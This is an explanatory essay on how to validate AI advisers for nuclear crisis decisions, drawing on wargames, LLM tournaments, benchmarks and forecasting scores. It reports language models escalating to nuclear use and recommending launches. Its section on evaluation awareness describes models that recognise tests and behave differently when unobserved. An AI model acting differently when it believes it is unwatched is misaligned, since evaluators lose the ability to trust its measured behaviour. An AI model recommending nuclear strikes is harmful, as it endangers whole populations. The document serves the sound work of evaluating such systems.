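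Other human games have ended very differently. Rautenbach describes Proud Prophet, an American game from 1983, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that left the world in ruins. The game contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. That influence may have been justified, but one game cannot show how often a real crisis would end the same way.

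More recent researchers have repeated the same game many times, changing one thing at a time. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used an online game called SIGNAL to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have smaller or more specific effects than ordinary ones. In 210 games the players had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they also had tailored ones. Nuclear use was slightly more common with tailored weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant, even when they left out the last round, in which players no longer have a future to worry about.

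An experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference. If players used nuclear weapons in about half the games, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of roughly 14 percentage points. It would be less likely to detect a smaller gap, such as a five-point rise in nuclear use, which most people would consider important.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a weakness. Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that were confident in their cyber weapon were more dangerous, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams with a weakness also tended to let subordinates launch without further orders,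 or to automate the launch decision.

That result might apply to an AI adviser that makes a leader more confident, although the game tested cyber weapons rather than advisers. It also shows that human wargames can be good at revealing dangers for the designers to investigate. But having 580 players does not make the game more like a real crisis, just as entering each nuclear crisis twice in a dataset does not add evidence.

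Researchers usually have to choose between players who resemble real decision-makers and a large number of players. Cold War officials were close to the people who would decide, but they played few games and rarely repeated one. According to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, the team behind the game SIGNAL wanted a much larger and wider group than the usual experts, which allowed it to collect hundreds of games. Reddie's slides for the arms control school ISODARCO (2024) list the difference between elite and non-elite players as an open problem.

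Human wargames give more reliable results when evaluators build a known correct answer into the scenario. Evaluators could have the adviser report that a radar has detected missiles when the radar data in the players' folder show nothing, then count how many teams notice. They could also compare teams with and without an adviser. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) list whether planners should build decision-support algorithms into nuclear command and control as a question for wargames. Rautenbach suggests varying whether players have such support.

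Suppose a warning label raises the share of teams that catch a planted error from 50 to 70 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, detecting this would take about 90 teams in each group, which is a large but feasible experiment. It would show whether people catch that sort of error in a game, but tired, frightened staff in a real crisis might do worse. It would also not show whether the adviser's recommendation was good.

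### Payne's tournament of language models

Language models are much cheaper to use as players than officials are. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

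The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could promise restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time.

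They chose from an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. It has 30 rungs, which Payne numbered from −95 to 1,000, though the models saw only descriptions:

| Part of the ladder | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 | |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 3 to 100 | Sanctions, artillery exchanges, all-out conventional war |
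| Nuclear threats and first use | 125 to 450 | A nuclear test, a tactical strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes, a threat to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

At nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally landing one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder than the action the model chose. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

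No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action, and 18 per cent of the time after an action at or above the level of a tactical strike.

Press accounts disagree about what the study's 95% figure measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear signalling (threats and displays) in the headline, but later quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* uses it for both. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use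 at about 75%.

Payne's paper gives 95 per cent for two different things, and both fit its data. Both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games, and one side did in the remaining game. At least one side also reached the rung for tactical nuclear use or higher in 20 games. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself on an alliance dispute, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond signalling.

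The paper also describes tactical use as less common than signalling, which sounds like a contradiction. But its figures for each model count sides, and there are two sides to a game:

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both by accident |

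By this count, 32 of 42 sides (76 per cent) reached the tactical rung, which may be where Live Science's figure comes from. Computer Weekly reports a tactical rate of 79 per cent for GPT-5.2, but that is Gemini's rate, and GPT-5.2's was 64 per cent.

The summary "At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games" is fair, but the true share of games with a nuclear strike could be a little lower. The count includes every rung from 450 upwards, and the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, not strikes. A side that made such a threat without firing anything would still count as having used nuclear weapons.

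Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Nine games had no limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical rung in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight games with deadlines. Claude won every open-ended game against another model but only a third of those with deadlines.

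GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. A forecasting adviser that had scored well on the open-ended games could have made the same mistake, and so could an adviser with a good peacetime record when a crisis begins.

The deadline may not fully explain the change. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. The models were told in one scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would mean prison or execution for their leaders. Such stakes could make a player more aggressive even without a deadline.

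The study is also small, at 21 games. If the games were independent draws from the same kind of crisis, a result of 20 out of 21 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 76 to nearly 100 per cent. No humans played the same games, so the results do not show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

### Whether the game or the model causes escalation

Payne's rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. Each turn, the side on the higher rung of the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side could also gain territory by using nuclear weapons against conventional forces. A threat to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, so a state could attack its opponent's capital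 and win.

Ranking advisers by games won would have put Claude first and GPT-5.2 last in the open-ended games. GPT-5.2 lost largely because it avoided escalating, which would count in its favour by almost any other standard. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and does not offer the win rate as a measure of good advice, but a vendor could present it as one.

Panda and Reddie suggest the models' training data as a plausible cause, though they have not tested this. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, with far less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and officials' private doubts seldom get published. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about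 how humans would fight a war. This is less of a drawback when validating an AI adviser, because the aim is to learn about the model.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from how the game is set up. They had AI players represent Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking them from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

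League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they cannot tell whether set goals or menus of moves explain the difference from Payne's results. Putting the two studies together shows what is missing:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe their moves freely | No war in League and Dawson's first two versions | Nuclear use in their third version |
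| Players choose from a menu | Neither study tried this | Nuclear use in nearly all of Payne's games |

The third version seems to have kept the free-form moves. If so, models can escalate to nuclear use without a menu, which makes the goal the more likely cause. But a few runs are weak evidence, and the two studies also used different scenarios. League and Dawson propose filling in the whole table with a single model, a single scenario and a few hundred runs. Someone should do this, since it would be cheap compared with almost anything else in nuclear policy.

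Different models behave differently in the same game, so the game cannot fully explain their behaviour. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional state in the last round of a confrontation. Only that state had nuclear weapons, its leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. In one version, the state was certain to win even without launching. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 English runs of that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

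GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games, yet it launched almost every time in Touchent's. An evaluator who used only Payne's games would have reached the opposite conclusion about the model from one who used only Touchent's. Touchent also set the models to spend little effort on reasoning, which may explain some of the difference.

The wording also mattered. With the same scenario in Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero. When Touchent kept the English prompt but added an instruction to write all the analysis in English, the rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. With an instruction to write it in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Most people would expect the language of the analysis to make no difference to whether a state should launch. Thirty runs is also a small sample, since zero launches in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5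 per cent.

A buyer should ask for results across several scenarios, goals and wordings, and for the worst result as well as the average. Running one model many more times on the same prompt does not help because, as League and Dawson point out, repetition does not remove a bias that affects every run.

Two earlier studies prompted much of this work. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several language models run simulated countries and found that the models tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed a lot with details of the scenario. Unlike Payne's study, this one included a human comparison, but its players had no nuclear options. The models in both studies are now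 several generations old.

### Where simulation has earned trust

In other fields, people trust simulations with their lives. When two airliners get too close, a collision avoidance system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed a newer system, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They tested it mostly in simulation because they could not arrange thousands of near-collisions between real aircraft.

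The engineers used months of radar recordings from American airspace to learn how aircraft fly when their paths converge, and generated huge numbers of realistic encounters from those patterns. They would have noticed if their simulator had predicted twice as many close encounters as the radar recorded. The physics of a climbing airliner is well known, and the engineers already knew from older collision avoidance systems how quickly pilots respond to an instruction and how often they ignore it. The FAA also tested a prototype on real aircraft.

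American nuclear warheads are another example. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992, but its weapons laboratories still assess every year whether the warheads would work. They rely on computer simulations, along with laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing parts. The country carried out more than 1,000 explosive tests before 1992, so scientists can simulate an old test and compare the result with the original measurements. They trust the simulations most for warheads that closely resemble tested designs, and less for new designs or effects of age that no test included.

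Aircraft and warhead models come close to meeting Hodges and Dewar's conditions for validation, because engineers can observe aircraft and explosions, the physics doesn't change, and there is plenty of data. A simulated nuclear crisis might use the same warhead data but still lack comparable data on the leader who decides whether to fire. League and Dawson, analysts at Livermore, one of the laboratories that assess the warheads, call calibration the great challenge for AI wargames.

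Researchers have suggested validating AI players by comparing them with mathematically optimal play, historical cases and human players. Each comparison could expose a bad player. In the researchers' Napoleonic games, for example, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the simulated world, which suggests that the model was reproducing the historical record. They acknowledge that none of these comparisons fully solves the problem.

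### The chance that the simulator is wrong

A simulator can report a very low failure rate and be badly wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about claims that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They pointed out that such a claim is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Let f be the failure rate that a simulator reports, q the chance that the simulator is wrong, and g the failure rate if it is wrong. The overall failure rate is then

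(1 − q) × f + q × g

Suppose a vendor's simulator reports that an adviser gives disastrous advice in 1 out of 10,000 crises. A buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator is wrong, and that in that case the true rate is 5 per cent. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00509

or about 0.5 per cent. That is roughly fifty times the reported rate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the simulator is wrong.

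Even if the vendor improved the adviser until its failure rate in the simulator was one in a million, the overall failure rate would still be about 0.5 per cent. To lower the overall rate to 1 in 1,000, the buyer would have to believe that the simulator had less than a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. More runs cannot justify that belief, because they all use the same simulator.

Both q and g are judgements. Someone who thinks 10 per cent is too pessimistic can use 1 per cent instead, which gives an overall rate of about 0.06 per cent, still six times the reported rate. For a simulated nuclear crisis, 10 per cent seems generous to the vendor, given how much wargame results depend on who designed the game.

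Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Their calculation left out a reaction, so repeating it more carefully would not have helped, and they discovered the mistake only when the bomb exploded. A crisis simulator could also leave out something important, and discovering that during a real crisis could be disastrous.

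### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. Aircraft simulations don't have this problem, because an aircraft behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They gave models a mixture of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

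Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated safety tests. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test, the model behaved worse in some tests. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 after preliminary tests. The model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

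These rates probably underestimate the problem, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They also come from general safety tests, and a nuclear wargame may be easier to recognise if its countries have invented names such as State Alpha.

Suppose an adviser gives reckless advice in 1 per cent of the crises it recognises as tests and in 10 per cent of those it takes to be real. If it recognises 80 per cent of an evaluator's scenarios, the evaluator will measure

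0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

In a real crisis that the adviser took to be real, the rate would be 10 per cent. A larger test would estimate the 2.8 per cent more precisely.

A wargame could also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a real crisis. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. In the game, Sonnet often recommended a launch. It may have treated the launch as a harmless game move, in which case the test overstated the danger. Or a real user could get the same recommendation by describing a real crisis as a game. The launch rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

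Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, with real place names, messy reports and long quiet periods, and check whether the model's advice changes. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, although the methods are still immature. The most convincing test would feed a simulated attack into the adviser's normal data during an ordinary shift, so that nothing distinguished it from a real one. But such a test could cause another false alarm like the one in November 1979.

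## Scoring advice when no correct answer is known

Suppose an adviser recommends a naval blockade in a test, and the evaluators can't determine from history or a simulator whether that was right. They can still repeat the question to see whether the answer changes, compare the answer with what experts would have said, or test the adviser on other questions with known answers. These checks are worth doing, but none of them measures whether the blockade was good advice.

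### Asking the same question again

CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked with the US Department of Defense on testing language models, ran a large consistency test on nuclear questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 short scenarios. Two international relations specialists wrote the scenarios from research on nuclear policy and catalogues of past disputes, and removed details that would identify particular cases.

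Each scenario ends in a multiple-choice question. In 76 of them, a state must decide how far to escalate, and it can choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional force, to use conventional force, to threaten nuclear force, or to use nuclear force. The other 75 cover arms control, non-proliferation (acting against another state's nuclear programme), and proliferation (seeking one's own nuclear weapons), with 25 scenarios each.

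The researchers put different real states in the decision-maker's role and added sentences to many of the scenarios, which turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Every model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of 9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 responses. On the escalation prompts, the models often disagreed with themselves:

| Model | All five runs agreed | Runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear options |
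|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The 43 per cent could come from models that usually give the same answer. If a model gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five runs would agree on 0.85⁵ = 44 per cent of prompts. Even so, two officers who asked that model the same question would get different answers about one time in four. The real models' consistency also varied more from prompt to prompt. At least four of the five runs agreed on 67 per cent of escalation prompts, compared with 84 per cent for the hypothetical model, so on some prompts the real models had no clearly most common answer.

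The share of escalation responses in which the model chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. No model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its responses, and Claude never chose it. These results differ greatly from those of Payne's wargames, whose rules rewarded escalation.

Inconsistency is evidence against an adviser. If a question has one best answer and the adviser's most common answer appears in 60 per cent of runs, the adviser can be right in at most 60 per cent of them. Alternating between two options does no harm if they are about equally good, but that is a weak defence for recommending both a nuclear threat and no escalation at all for the same prompt, which happened on 11 per cent of the prompts.

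Consistent advice can still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. The one-line program that always reports "no attack" would also get a perfect consistency score.

Vendors can also raise the score without improving the advice. They could run the model five times and report only the majority answer. The model that gives one answer 85 per cent of the time would then give it about 97 per cent of the time. They could also lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. For most of the five models tested, all now old, rewording could change the advice more than random variation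 had. A buyer should therefore ask for results on reworded questions as well as repeated ones.

Some changes to a question should change the answer. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of escalation responses when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. This could be prejudice picked up from the training text, or it could reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their design. They also told the models that the state's survival was at stake and, in a second sentence, raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. A threat to survival is arguably a good reason to consider stronger measures, while mentioning a nuclear strike is not, but the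 two sentences always appeared together, so their effects cannot be separated.

The benchmark's recommendations for tests without correct answers are sensible, and most have a result behind them:

- **Repeat every prompt and report how often the answers agree.** A single run could have shown DeepSeek as either restrained or aggressive on 42 per cent of prompts.
- **Shuffle the options and count answers by meaning.** On arms control, Llama picked whichever option came second 65 per cent of the time.
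- **Test each subject separately.** Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.
- **Vary the state being advised as well as the wording.**
- **Check whether the list leaves out answers the model would give.** When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control responses. In all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.
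- **Report refusals and failures.** GLM gave no valid answer just over 200 times.
- **Give every scenario equal weight,** so that those with more versions do not dominate.
- **Document how the scenarios were written.**

An evaluator also needs something to compare the results with, but no human experts answered the benchmark's questions. It is therefore unknown whether officials asked the same question five times would give consistent answers more than 43 per cent of the time. The results also apply only to the bare models, so an adviser that combines one of them with its own instructions and secret documents may behave differently and needs its own test.

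### Matching a trusted person

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called In the Moment for decisions with no agreed right answer. When DARPA (2022) announced it, programme manager Matt Turek said that the usual ways of evaluating AI require people to agree on the right answer. In the Moment instead measures how closely software matches the decisions of a trusted human. Turek (2024) defines trust in the software as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to it.

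The programme began with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too many casualties must decide whom to treat first. Participants work through cases that reveal their priorities, such as whether they would treat someone from their own unit first, or put a victim ahead of the attacker who caused the injuries. Each participant then sees decisions from a system that closely matches those priorities, one that does not, and an unadjusted baseline. They rate how much they trust each one and choose which they would rather delegate to.

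*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, reports that 64 military medical staff trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was only 0.22, so the match explained about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they picked the matched one 85 per cent of the time. Both figures can be right, because someone may rate two systems almost equally and still usually prefer the same one.

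British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 and told participants only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes the design but gives no results. The US programme has moved on to cybersecurity. According to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the contractor Kitware, DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions, up from 60 per cent.

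These results show that developers can make software copy a person's priorities, and that this makes the person more willing to rely on it. But a leader inclined to launch on a doubtful warning would presumably prefer an adviser with the same inclination, and the extra trust makes things worse if that adviser is wrong.

Designing an adviser to copy people's priorities makes most sense when people disagree about what they want. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a history of the Cuban missile crisis by James Blight and David Welch, who write that the hawks favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster. The doves wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear war, even if that meant a less effective policy. Developers could in principle build an adviser to match either group.

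However, the right advice also depends on how the Soviets would have responded, and sharing a leader's priorities does not help an adviser to estimate that. Suppose a leader would accept a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war to remove the missiles, but not a 10 per cent risk. An adviser with the same priorities might estimate the risk of an air strike at 1 per cent when it is really 20 per cent. It would then recommend a strike that the leader would have rejected if they had known the real risk.

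*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate should weigh how well an agent's values match their own against its accuracy and the actions available to it. For a particular kind of problem, a more accurate agent can be the better choice even if its values are quite different. The score from In the Moment covers the match in values, but accuracy is harder to check for a nuclear adviser.

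### Nuclear experts do not agree with each other

An evaluator who scores advice by agreement has to decide whose opinion counts, and experts disagree enormously about nuclear risk. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) points out that experts will disagree on decisions that have no single right answer, such as triage.

For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The participants included superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions.

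| Group | Number of people | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

An adviser could give any figure from 0.15 to 18.5 per cent and still fall within the middle half of either the experts' or the superforecasters' estimates. A vendor could therefore wait for the adviser's answer and then choose the panel that agrees with it.

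Estimates differ even more for specific crises. For the Carnegie study, Jamie Kwong and her colleagues held three workshops in 2024 with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts. They asked how likely imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, were to escalate from one stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimate would imply an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, while another's would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

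The Carnegie Endowment thinks the tiniest estimates probably all mean "practically impossible", so the differences among them matter little. But large disagreements can also build up from smaller ones. If one person puts the chance of escalation at 10 per cent at each of five steps and another puts it at 1 per cent, their overall probabilities are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion. Participants' professional backgrounds did not predict how dangerous they thought the crises were, so choosing only nuclear specialists or only forecasters would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

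People can also give the same probability for different reasons. Participants were typically 70 to 75 per cent sure which path an all-out nuclear war would have taken, but between them they named five to eight different paths as the most likely for each crisis. An adviser that gave the same probability as an expert might therefore be warning about a different danger.

Evaluators could score advice against the median answer of a large expert panel, which is less arbitrary than picking one expert. Williams and colleagues asked human forecasters to predict the median expert's forecast and scored them on how close they came, because most of the questions will not have answers for years. Earlier research suggests that forecasts collected this way can be as accurate as those from people rewarded for matching real events. The method may work less well for a language model, which has probably read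 much of what the experts have published and could predict their median without being good at predicting crises.

Expert panels are better at finding bad advice than at confirming good advice. If the members hold a wide range of views and none of them would defend a recommendation, the developers should find out where it came from. If half of them would defend it, the evaluators have learned only that it falls within the normal range of opinion.

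### Forecasts that can be scored

An adviser's forecasts about troop movements, sanctions or embassy closures do have correct answers, but they can be scored only if the adviser names an event, a deadline and a probability. The probability has to be a number, because words can be misread. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good.

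The Brier score of a set of N forecasts is the average of their squared errors:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

As before, p is the forecast and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser makes three forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles move to the border by Friday | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The adversary recalls its ambassador this month | 20% | No | 0.04 |
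| The military exercise ends on schedule | 90% | No | 0.81 |

The Brier score is 0.94 / 3 = 0.31. Saying 50 per cent every time would have given a better score, 0.25, because the one overconfident forecast raised the average by more than the other two lowered it. With a few hundred forecasts, evaluators could also check the adviser's calibration, as they could with the weather forecaster's 70 per cent days.

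Language models have become good at forecasting on ordinary questions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best model on ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasts, with a Brier score of about 0.08 against 0.10. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and newer models may already have caught up.

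A high score on ForecastBench would be a good reason to consider a model for ordinary political forecasting, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform in a nuclear crisis. Williams and colleagues note that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve in one to six months. An adviser in a crisis would be asked about the next few hours or days, and about events that have never happened.

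### Why rare events defeat the score

Suppose the true chance of nuclear use is 1 in 1,000 per crisis, and each of four advisers gives one fixed probability in every crisis. The table shows their Brier scores after twenty crises without nuclear use, and after 1,000 crises, one of which involved nuclear use.

| Forecast in every crisis | After 20 crises, no use | After 1,000 crises, one use |
|---|---|---|
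| 0% | 0 | 0.001000 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0034 |

After twenty crises without nuclear use, the adviser that treats nuclear use as impossible has a perfect score. Even after 1,000 crises and one nuclear war, its score is only a millionth worse than that of an adviser that gave the correct probability every time. Some evaluators prefer a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to any adviser that forecast 0 per cent for a crisis in which nuclear weapons were used. Until nuclear weapons are used, it also ranks the lowest forecast first.

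In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 human forecasters about several catastrophic risks, including whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. None did, so a forecast of 0% would have earned the best possible score.

Kwong and her colleagues point out that forecasters normally improve their calibration by comparing their probabilities with what happened, but forecasters of nuclear use have almost nothing to compare them with. Because the probabilities are low, accurate calibration would require a large number of nuclear uses and near-misses.

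When no correct answer is known, organisations have relied on people with good records on other questions. For IST's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), the forecasting platform Metaculus supplied forecasters from the top 2 per cent of its users to answer questions about nuclear use and other topics. This approach is reasonable when no better record exists, but it assumes that skill on ordinary questions carries over to nuclear ones.

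There is some evidence against relying too heavily on forecasters' track records. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. These estimates could not all have been close to the true risk, although the forecasters' records had given no reason to expect such a gap.

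An AI adviser can answer tens of thousands of questions more cheaply than human forecasters can. Evaluators could collect 30,000 questions about unlikely but ordinary events, such as a coup in a particular country in a particular week. If the adviser gave each event a probability of 0.1 per cent, about 30 should happen. If 300 did, evaluators would know that its small probabilities are far too small. This test would be well worth doing, because people and software get little practice with such small probabilities. But it would not show that the adviser understands what makes a leader use a nuclear weapon.

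Scoring the early stages of escalation also helps somewhat, but most of the uncertainty lies in the later steps, as it did in Hellman's model.

### Sealed advice during a live crisis

The cleanest test is to run the adviser during a real crisis without letting anyone act on its output. It would receive the same reports as the staff, and its forecasts and recommendations would go into a sealed file for evaluators to open afterwards.

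Having the adviser make forecasts from real, current reports, without showing them to leaders, removes several of the problems with other tests. The adviser cannot have read about the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. A model is also less likely to recognise a test when the reports are real. And since no leader sees the forecasts, a warning cannot lead anyone to prevent the attack it predicts, which would make it look like a false alarm.

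Before the crisis starts, an independent body should define which crises count, fix the software version, and decide which questions the adviser will answer each day. The operators can then publish a hash, a short code computed from the contents of each day's file of answers. The code reveals nothing useful about the advice, but changing even one character of the file would produce a different code. The independent body should also open every file, since a vendor that could choose which ones to reveal would choose the good ones.

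People have already recorded forecasts during a live crisis, though they did not seal them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus recruited professional forecasters to answer questions about nuclear risk that year and published their forecasts and reasoning in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in 2022, which is consistent with both a very low risk and a fairly high one.

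Even a perfectly run sealed test would produce evidence slowly. If an adviser had made 50 forecasts a day during the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, evaluators would have 200 forecasts to score. But these would all concern the same leaders and the same dispute, so an adviser that misjudged one leader might get dozens wrong together. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that n correlated ones are worth:

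n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 200 and r = 0.2, the answer is about 5. Asking more questions would barely help, because however many the adviser answered, one crisis could never be worth more than 1/r = 5 independent forecasts.

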